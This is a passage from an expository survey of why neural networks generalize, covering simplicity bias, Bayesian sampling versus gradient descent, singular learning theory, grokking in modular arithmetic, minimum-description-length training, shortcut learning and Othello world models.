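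Changing the spread of the weights affects training as well as the prior, so poor training could have caused the extra mistakes. This prediction is evidence against that explanation, because it is calculated from only the prior and the data and still reproduces the main differences between the two versions.

In another test, the researchers discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a limit on complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the remaining networks usually could not fit the data. As the limit rose past that level, the random learner's error grew steadily. The error of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed, because its own bias already kept it away from the complex functions that the limit would have excluded.

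### From switches to images

Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Fully connected tanh networks did worse on new images when they had more layers or a larger spread of starting weights. For the digits, a larger spread made complex functions much more likely. The researchers measured complexity by how many images lay close to a boundary between two answers. Corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the network with the stronger bias toward simplicity.

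These networks were too large for the full calculation of prior and data, so this evidence rests on their resemblance to the networks in the seven-switch experiments. In both sets of experiments, the researchers weakened the bias below its usual level but could not make it much stronger, so they could not test whether a stronger preference would instead make the network miss complex targets.

They also try to explain only why networks with so many weights generalize at all, not why one architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) beats another. The simplicity bias may explain why both networks in the random-label experiment beat guessing when the labels were true, but it does not explain why the Inception network did so much better than the fully connected one.

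### Architecture or optimizer?

The measured prior describes networks before training, so how much it matters depends on how much bias training adds. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a common belief that gradient-based training is biased towards solutions that generalize well. A clear example of such a bias is found in separating two groups of points with a straight line. If one line can separate them, many usually can, and Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent moves towards the one with the largest *margin*, or distance to the nearest points.

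In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argued that the architecture matters more than the optimizer. They compared the functions found by training with those found by *Bayesian sampling*, which draws weights at random and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. For a network trained on 10,000 images of digits, they defined a function by its odd-or-even answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 possible functions. They trained the network a million times and took a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process.

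The average error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes under both methods. For most of the common functions, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten. Training and Bayesian sampling also matched well on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent.

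One explanation for the agreement between training and Bayesian sampling is that if the weights for one function fill a vastly larger region than the weights for its rivals, training is likely to enter that region first. The two methods should agree less when the regions are closer in size. With 20% of the training labels randomized, the average error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for Bayesian sampling, and only about a quarter of training runs ended in a function that sampling also found. The agreement therefore seems to depend on clean data with a strong pattern.

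Other evidence shows Bayesian sampling predicting new data less well than ordinary training. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found this when they sampled networks of finite width with a random-walk method instead of using the formula for infinite width.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. One of their methods drew random weights until a network fit every training example. With very small training sets, they found that such methods were about as accurate on new examples as stochastic gradient descent. This would be strong evidence that the architecture is responsible for the bias, because random guessing selects among the networks that fit only by how often each comes up.

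Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison between guessed and trained networks. They used LeNet, a small image network, and 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, average accuracy on new images was 82.8% for guessed networks and 83.6% for trained ones. With standard starting weights, the accuracy of trained networks rose to 96.3%, while that of guessed networks hardly changed. The original weights were so large that a network's answers became extremely confident as soon as it fitted the images, which left almost no error to correct, so training effectively stopped.

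Coin tosses would have scored 50%, so guessing gained 33 points over chance and good training gained about 13 more. Most of the improvement over chance is therefore available without gradient descent. But training also reduced the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, which matters to anyone who wants a reliable system. The two sides disagree partly because one compares networks with chance and the other compares them with each other.

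Peleg and Hein also found that extra width helped trained networks but not guessed ones, and that extra depth hurt both. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer and the harm from depth to the architecture.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, argues from worked examples that the simplicity bias does not depend on the optimizer and arises differently in wide networks than in deep ones. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks uniformly at random among all weight settings that fit the data. They prove that if the learner's network has D layers of W units, and a smaller network with d layers of w units could explain the data, then after n examples the chance of a wrong answer on a new input is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

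The proof embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, w of the W units reproduce the small network and must be unaffected by the other units, which restricts about w × W weights. The weights into the other units can take almost any value, because those units' outputs have no effect. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, only about 1% of the weights are restricted, so networks of this kind fill a comparatively large share of the space. Choosing weights at random therefore favours a function that a small network can compute, even if the learner has no preference for it.

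The theorem still assumes that a small network can explain the data, so it doesn't show whether real targets are simple. It is also weak for noisy data. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is roughly W × ε. For a width W of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because the error is a probability and can't exceed 1.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guessing can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. The table is known to have low *rank*, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few rows. For example, a 100-by-100 table of rank 1 has 10,000 entries, but 199 numbers determine it. The network produces the table by multiplying several matrices of weights.

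As the network gets wider, guessing becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the measurements. Each entry of the table becomes a sum of contributions from very many units, and the entries behave like independent random numbers, so matching some of them gives no information about the rest. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent does well on this task. But as the network gets deeper, guessing improves until it is perfect, at least for networks that only multiply matrices and have suitably scaled weights. A product of many random matrices is close to a low-rank table, so a deep architecture has the right bias.

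This does not contradict Madhow and Wang, whose guarantee also weakens as the network widens. Depth, however, helped guessing in the theorem but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Whether the architecture or the optimizer supplies the bias seems to depend on the task and the shape of the network.

### What sampling cannot reach

Guessing quickly becomes infeasible as the training set grows. A random function fits 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,536 tries. Fitting the 10,000 digits would take about 2^2,000 tries by the estimate above, even with the network's bias. According to Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, doubling the number of test images also roughly squares the number of samples needed, so they used at most 100 images.

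Studies of larger networks therefore rely on Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks that do not learn new internal features from the data. Large language models do learn such features, which may explain much of their usefulness. Mingard, Rees and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the untrained network's simplicity bias.

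Barak and colleagues studied networks trained on hidden parities. The networks learned these rules, even though random networks almost never compute them. This is a reason to doubt that a prior measured before training predicts what a network will learn.

The seven-switch experiments also can't distinguish generalization from structure recovery. All 128 inputs have the same length, and the training cases are a random sample of them. A network that correctly predicts the outputs for the remaining inputs may have learned a procedure that would work for 70 switches, or it may have learned only a regular pattern in a table of 128 entries.

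A language model that learns a new rule from a textbook starts from weights already shaped by earlier training. That training has changed which functions the model favours, so the relevant prior is that of the trained model, and sampling random weights cannot reveal it.

### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, can be used to study a particular trained solution without sampling every possible network. Its *learning coefficient*, λ, describes how quickly the loss, a measure of error, rises as the weights move away from that solution. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases.

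Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is only u², because v has no effect, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. In an ordinary statistical model, where every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights cancel out or have no effect.

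The theory then compares solutions by their *free energy*, which for n training examples is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss per example. The two terms come from multiplying how well the solution fits by how much room it has. In Bayesian learning, a solution's fit contributes a factor of e^(−nL) to its probability. The weights must also be accurate to within a loss of about 1/n, which leaves a volume of about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives F, so the solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

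If a simple solution with λ = 10 and a complex one with λ = 50 have the same loss, the simple solution is n^40 times as probable after n examples, or 10^120 times after 1,000. If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example, the simple solution has an advantage of 40 ln n in log probability from its lower λ, and the complex one has an advantage of 0.01n from its lower loss.

| Examples, n | Advantage of the simple solution, 40 ln n | Advantage of the complex solution, 0.01n | More probable solution |
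|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 276 | 10 | simple |
| 10,000 | 368 | 100 | simple |
| 43,000 | 427 | 430 | almost equal |
| 100,000 | 461 | 1,000 | complex |

After about 43,000 examples, the complex solution becomes more probable. The change is abrupt because small differences between the advantages make a huge difference in probability. The preference for simplicity is therefore temporary when a more complex solution predicts better. The simplicity argument needs this to be true if the true rule is longer than a crude approximation to it. The same theory predicts that a Bayesian learner's average extra loss on new examples is about λ/n, so a low λ also means faster learning.

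Singular learning theory explains how simplicity can matter without an explicit penalty on complexity. The introductory post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* contrasts it with the popular explanation that training settles in broad basins of the loss. A basin's breadth at one scale is less informative than the learning coefficient λ, which describes how the volume of parameters that meet the required accuracy changes as that requirement gets stricter.

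Redundant weights are only part of the explanation, however. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* notes that a network can often fit the correctly labelled digit training set and a randomly labelled test set at the same time. Such a network can therefore express more functions that generalize badly than functions that generalize well. The theory shows that Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low λ, but the architecture determines which functions have a low λ. Its formulas also describe Bayesian learning with a large amount of data, and gradient descent may behave differently.

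### From λ to program length

The term λ ln n resembles a description length, because it measures how precisely the weights must be specified. In bits, it is λ log₂ n, which after 43,000 examples is about 154 for λ = 10 and 770 for λ = 50. It grows with the data, unlike the length of a fixed program, because more data require more precise weights. If solutions that implement short programs also had low λ, singular learning theory would connect the geometry of networks to Solomonoff induction.

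Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani (2025) studied this connection in *Programs as Singularities*, using Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. They allowed each instruction in a program to be a probabilistic mixture of instructions, so that programs become points in a continuous space, like the weights of a network. The geometry around a program depends on how errors in its instructions affect the output. Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometries, so a Bayesian learner can favour one over the other. A prior over functions does not distinguish between them. The result is a theorem about Turing machines, and does not show that the λ of a trained language model follows the length of any program.

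Lucius Bushnaq's blog post *From SLT to AIT* (2025) adapts Solomonoff's argument to Bayesian learning with neural networks. The learner's extra prediction error has an upper bound that depends on how much of the weight space contains good solutions. As in Solomonoff's theorem, the bound applies to the total error on a sequence, even if the inputs change along the way. Relating the bound to program length requires showing that short programs fill a large share of the weight space, which depends on how the network represents them.

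Loops are one reason a short program might have a high λ. In Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem, a network's description could include a repeated block once and state the number of copies. In an ordinary network, each layer has its own weights, so training has to set every copy of the block separately. A loop that adds a few bits to a program can then add to λ each time it repeats.

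## Small networks trained on known rules

When researchers choose the rule that produces the training data, they can check whether a network has learned that rule or only something that resembles it. If the network is small enough, they can also look for the rule in its weights. These experiments are a more direct test of whether networks recover structure than accuracy on photographs is, although the rules and the networks are tiny.

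### Delayed generalization

Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, 70 + 60 modulo 113 is 17.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of such operations. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Each network saw a random part of its table during training and had to work out the rest, as in a Sudoku.

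One table contained division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. It fitted these almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 updates, but its answers for the other half were hardly better than chance until about 100,000 updates and became almost perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

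When the training set was large, accuracy on the training and test entries rose more or less together, but the delay grew quickly as the set shrank. For a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing 1% of the data raised the median number of updates needed to do well on the test entries by 40–50%.

Rules with shorter formulas were not always easier for the network to learn. Even when trained on 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorized the training entries and had not learned the rule after 100,000 updates. More training might have changed that result. The network did learn "divide if y is odd, subtract if y is even", which takes longer to write.

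A network's measure of simplicity can be very different from ours, as multiplication shows. Modulo 5, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat, so multiplying two of these numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 4. If we leave out zero and rename the symbols, the multiplication table modulo 5 becomes the addition table modulo 4. The same is true for every prime modulus, with addition modulo one less than the prime. For a network that sees only unlabelled symbols, multiplication modulo 97 without zero is therefore exactly as hard as addition modulo 96.

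### The algorithm in the weights

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. It memorized these quickly and generalized to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network converts addition into rotation. It places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle so that each step from one number to the next rotates by k/113 of a full circle, where k is a whole number called the *frequency*. With k = 14, the number 70 lies at 242.1° and 60 lies at 156.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, where 17 lies.

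The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. These are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60. To add the angles A and B, it uses a standard identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

The right-hand side is 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The score is 1 for 17, but 25 comes very close, because eight steps of this size make almost exactly one full turn. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores. Nanda and colleagues found five important frequencies in their main network. With equal weight on each, the scores for 17 and 25 are:

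| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Several tests support this account of the network. Sums of these five waves explain 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the network's error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The network therefore depends on the trigonometric calculation, and what remained of its other computations slightly hurt its performance.

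Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to follow the algorithm's development. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized examples without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric calculation gradually formed while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorized answers faded. As with the hidden parities of Barak and colleagues, the improvement was sudden, but the weights had been changing steadily for a long time before it.

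*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports delayed generalization in a network that generates an image of the answer. This network learns the same solution, encoding its inputs as waves and combining them with trigonometric identities.

These findings are among the best evidence that training can recover a rule and not only imitate its answers. But the test covers only a finite table. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so nobody can test it on those inputs, and a different modulus would require retraining. The algorithm also isn't the one that a preference for short computer programs would select, because most programming languages can express modular addition in one short line without trigonometry.

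### Why the network stops memorizing

Once a network has memorized its training data, the training error does little to change it further. Most of these experiments also use *weight decay*, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't generalize without regularization, meaning weight decay or some other measure that discourages overfitting. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other methods they tried.

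In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues explain how this penalty could favour the general rule. They picture two *circuits*, or mechanisms, within the network, one that memorizes examples and one that computes the rule. Either can reduce the remaining error by giving the right answers higher scores, but higher scores require larger weights. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights. The memorizing circuit develops quickly and the general one slowly. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can then reduce the total of error and penalty by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing one.

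The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. Memorizing requires smaller weights only when there are few examples. Branwen argues similarly about stored sums and the procedure for addition, but compares the number of bits instead of the size of the weights.

Varma and colleagues tested several consequences with modulus 113. They trained networks on random labels to isolate memorization and found that larger datasets required larger weights to produce the same scores. In networks that used the trigonometric rule, the required weight size did not depend on the amount of data.

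They also took networks that had already learned the whole table perfectly and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a critical amount of data, test accuracy fell almost to zero. The critical amount was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as their account predicts. In this *ungrokking*, training replaced the correct rule with memorized answers, even though nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the rule, because memorizing so few examples required smaller weights.

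Near the critical amount of training data, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one that settled at 83%. This is weaker evidence, because their theory allowed for mixtures of the two circuits but did not strictly require them.

The account is incomplete, as its proponents acknowledge. The network in Power and colleagues' division experiment generalized without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to that of weight decay. They leave open why the general circuit takes longer to develop.

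The delay alone does not show that a network is discovering an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) link the delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and could induce it by adding irrelevant inputs. The evidence that a network has learned modular addition comes from its weights and its answers, however long they took to appear.

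Designers can also build part of the solution into a network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the size of a network's internal signals, or makes it combine the two numbers regardless of order. The researchers expected these changes to remove the freedom to memorize and let the network skip most of the delay, and the paper reports a speedup on modular addition. In such a network, much of the preference for the right rule comes from designers who already knew something about the rule.

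### Different algorithms for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that different networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition. If only one simple program computed modular addition, they should all learn that one. With modulus 59, a standard transformer learned the rotation algorithm, which the paper calls the *Clock*, while a nearly identical transformer learned another, the *Pizza*. The two transformers differed only in attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each input symbol counts. Attention was constant in the Pizza network.

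The Pizza algorithm averages two positions instead of adding angles. On a 12-hour dial, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all give 1 o'clock. If we draw a straight line between the numbers in each pair, the three midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the dial. A network can therefore work out the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

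Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm side by side, and others used more complicated methods. Small changes in the network's width, attention or starting weights could change the algorithm, even when the training data stayed the same. Zhong and colleagues point out that the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, while the Pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. An algorithm's simplicity therefore depends on which operations the architecture can compute easily.

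In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Frequency 14 barely separates 17 from 25, but frequency 35 puts them on nearly opposite sides.

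McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers. They also prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores less than 90% of the right answer's score when the modulus is 113. Ten are enough when the modulus is 12,769. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about this logarithmic rate.

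Both groups can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. But this makes it harder to test the claim that different networks converge because few good programs exist. Whether two networks have found the same program depends on how much detail we ignore, and the program-synthesis hypothesis has no agreed definition of a program that would settle how much to ignore.

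### Automata and longer inputs

Rules for sequences allow a harder test than a finite table because researchers can try inputs longer than any in training. A standard example is an *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states in which each input symbol changes the state according to a fixed rule. A fan with the settings off, low and high is an automaton if one button moves it to the next setting and another turns it off. A short program can find the final setting after any number of button presses by following them one at a time.

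A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use a separate layer for each press in a long sequence, but it can process many presses at once. Each press can be written as a small table that gives the new setting for each old one, and two successive tables can be combined into one. Combining neighbouring pairs reduces 64 tables to 32, then 16, and after six rounds to a single table for the whole sequence. For some automata, a constant number of layers is enough.

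*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that transformers learn such shallow solutions, but that these are often unreliable. The transformers did worse than recurrent networks, which update an internal state after every symbol, on sequences that were longer than those in training or otherwise unlike them. One possible reason is that a transformer decides whether the number of ones is odd by counting them and then converting the count into an answer, so it would have trouble with counts that were rare in training.

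The parallel method for the fan is exact for sequences of any length if the network has enough layers, but the version that training found was reliable only on familiar inputs. The researchers could guide transformers towards the step-by-step solution by having them write out intermediate states and favour recent symbols. These models also worked on longer sequences.

The models that Abbe and colleagues trained on well-chosen steps also worked on longer inputs, but only on those less than twice the training length, whereas the rule works for any length. In both studies, the researchers had changed what the model writes or sees at each step, so that help explains the success as much as a general preference for short rules does.

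### Description length as a training objective

Weight decay favours small weights, which need not have short descriptions. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but written as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes more symbols than 1/10. A network could even store an entire text in the digits of one small weight. Abudy, Well and colleagues therefore tried penalizing description length directly in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025).

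Their objective follows the principle of *minimum description length*, or MDL. It adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. The description lists the network's units and connections and gives each weight as a fraction. A larger network lowers this total only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description.

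The researchers used recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in six artificial languages. One consists of strings of a's followed by equally many b's, and another adds equally many c's. The others contain balanced parentheses, balanced parentheses and square brackets, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and simple English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For every language, they already had a network that predicts perfectly.

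They then searched for networks with a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones with better scores. The starting population included the perfect network, so the experiment tested whether the search would keep it under each objective. The alternatives to MDL were a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), a penalty on their squares (L2, as in weight decay) and no penalty apart from a cap on network size. The table shows how many more bits than the theoretical optimum the selected networks needed for the test data.

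| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simple English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

A value slightly below zero is possible because the test set is finite. On every language, MDL came closest to the optimum or tied for closest within rounding. The other objectives overfit, selecting networks that encoded the training data in fewer bits than the perfect network did but did worse on the test data. For the English sentences, the network selected without a penalty took 2,625 bits to describe, compared with 870 for the perfect network and 414 for the one MDL selected. MDL also had the smallest test gaps overall when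 the search could change the weights but not the architecture.

A small average gap from the optimum is weak evidence that a network can count correctly on long strings. In the language of a's and b's, the L1 network gave zero probability to a symbol that came next in a test string, which made its true loss infinite. It scored within 0.2% of the optimum only after the researchers replaced the zero with a tiny probability. The test strings had up to 1,000 more a's than any in training, but each counted in proportion to its probability, which is about 10^(−16) for a string with 100 a's, so mistakes on long strings barely affected the score.

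MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. For parentheses and brackets, it selected a network of 327 bits over the perfect one of 579. The smaller network saved 252 bits and needed only about 9 more to encode the training data, but its test result was 2% worse. At that rate, the perfect network would have the shorter total only with about 29 times as much data. Minimizing description length can miss the true rule when the data contain too few cases where a shorter rule fails.

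Abudy and colleagues also applied gradient descent to perfect networks for three of the languages. Training moved every network away from the perfect solution, whether it used an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or none. Describing the weights took between 148 and 599 bits before training and between about 4,900 and 20,500 bits after it. Without a penalty, the final test results were still within 1% of the optimum, while the penalties made them up to 5% worse.

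These numbers are evidence that ordinary training does not select the shortest network, at least in this code. But the code exaggerates the change. If gradient descent moves a weight from 0.1 to 0.1000173, the fraction becomes much longer even if the network's answers stay practically the same. The PAC-Bayes bounds, by contrast, are tighter when the weights needn't be precise. A network might therefore have a long description by the measure of Abudy and colleagues and a fairly short one by a measure that tolerates imprecise weights.

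Abudy and colleagues describe the advantage of MDL as independent of the optimization method, but they tested MDL only with genetic search, because gradient descent can't handle a penalty that changes in jumps. They used one random seed, small networks and a starting population that already contained the answer. They therefore show that MDL is better at keeping a correct rule, but not that it would help a large transformer find one.

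### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A bias towards short rules favours a false rule over the true one when the false rule is shorter. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration of this problem. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies in which a preference for simplicity led networks to rely on superficial cues that fail under new conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues use the same two-part description length as Abudy and colleagues to predict when this will happen.

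Suppose a learner must decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A simple cue is whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This cue fails on ")(", because a closing parenthesis must come after its partner. Say the cue takes 100 bits to describe and the true rule takes 200.

If the cue is right on 90% of the training strings, the learner can assign the cue's answer a probability of 90%. Encoding the correct labels then takes an average of 0.469 bits per string, so the cue's total after N strings is 100 + 0.469N bits. The true rule needs no extra bits for the labels, so its total stays at 200 bits and becomes the shorter of the two after 213 strings. If the cue is wrong on only 1% of strings, this happens after about 1,240 strings.

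| Training strings | Cue wrong on 10% | Cue wrong on 1% | Cue never wrong | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 147 bits | 108 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 181 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 908 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 469,000 bits | 80,900 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits |

If every unbalanced string in the training data is missing a parenthesis, the cue and the true rule both classify every string correctly. The cue then stays 100 bits shorter than the true rule, however much data the learner sees from the same source. A few strings like ")(" from another source can change this. In a set of 10,000 strings, a learner that keeps the cue and lists its exceptions needs 14 bits to give the position of each one. Eight exceptions add 112 bits to the cue's total, which makes the true rule the shorter explanation.

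Marty and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with pictures of coloured handwritten digits. A small network had to decide whether a digit was below 5. A digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the answer 75% of the time. With little training data, the network relied on colour, and with more it switched to shape. It switched near the point where the calculated description length for shape fell below that for colour.

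In another version, more data eventually made the network less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. The colours matched the labels perfectly, but the label each colour stood for depended on which of two sources the picture came from. A pattern of pixels along the edge identified the source, and each source had 50 different patterns. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine them with the colours to predict every label.

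With a moderate amount of data, the network relied mainly on shape, because memorizing the patterns required too complicated a rule. With more data, it switched to the patterns and colours, which predicted better on these sources but would fail on a new one. A preference for simplicity thus protected the network from a complicated, unreliable rule, whereas in the first version it had led the network to a simple, unreliable one. In the first version, the network relied on shape once it had enough data, but in the second, too much data also made it abandon shape.

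Across many settings of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points correlated closely (0.976). But the prediction isn't independent of the networks' behaviour, because Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length from how much data the same kind of network needed to learn it separately, using a sequential coding method much like that of Yang and colleagues. A "simple" rule here is one that the network learns quickly. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each cue separately, together with how well each cue predicts, determines which cue the network uses when they compete, but not that networks prefer rules that are short in a language chosen without reference to the networks.

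Real networks also changed more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because they could use both cues at once, while the theory compares rules that each use only one. Marty and colleagues tested the theory only on simple images and small networks. They suggest that pretraining on varied data could reduce the amount of data needed to learn a reliable rule, since the rule takes fewer additional bits to describe if the model already recognizes the relevant features.

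## Games and simulated worlds

Unlike a network that learns modular addition from pairs of numbers and the right answers, a network trained on the moves of a game or the positions of a planet is given only what the rules of its world produce. If it predicts the next move or position well, it may have recovered those rules or found another method that gives the same predictions.

### The Othello board inside a transformer

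In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves, with each move given only as the name of a square. The lists did not show the board or state the rules, but the network learned to produce legal moves.

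The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, so the researchers looked for the board in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a list of moves. They trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to predict what was on each square from the activations. A non-linear probe did this accurately. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, did poorly.

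Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why linear probes had trouble reading a disc's colour from the network. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If it stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", the number for a disc that stays black switches between +1 and −1 each turn. To get the colour, a probe has to multiply this number by another that depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't multiply two of the network's values together. But a linear probe could read the board as "mine", "yours" and "empty".

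Both groups also changed the activations directly, as if a disc on the board had changed owner, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the internal board helps cause the predictions, although Li and colleagues claimed this kind of control only in certain situations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy by an unsupervised method.

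### What decoding leaves open

If a probe can recover the board from the network's activations, they contain enough information to reconstruct it. But so does the list of moves, since anyone who knows the rules can replay the game. A powerful enough probe could learn to replay the game itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. A linear probe is much less likely to do this, and the interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses the information.

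They don't show how the network computes the board from the moves. It could apply the rule for flipping discs or combine many rules of thumb that each work in some positions. In 2024, jylin04, Karvonen and others described the computations of an Othello network as a "bag of heuristics", and Nikankin and colleagues used the same phrase for how language models do arithmetic. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found hints that their network had several separate mechanisms for predicting legal moves late in the game.

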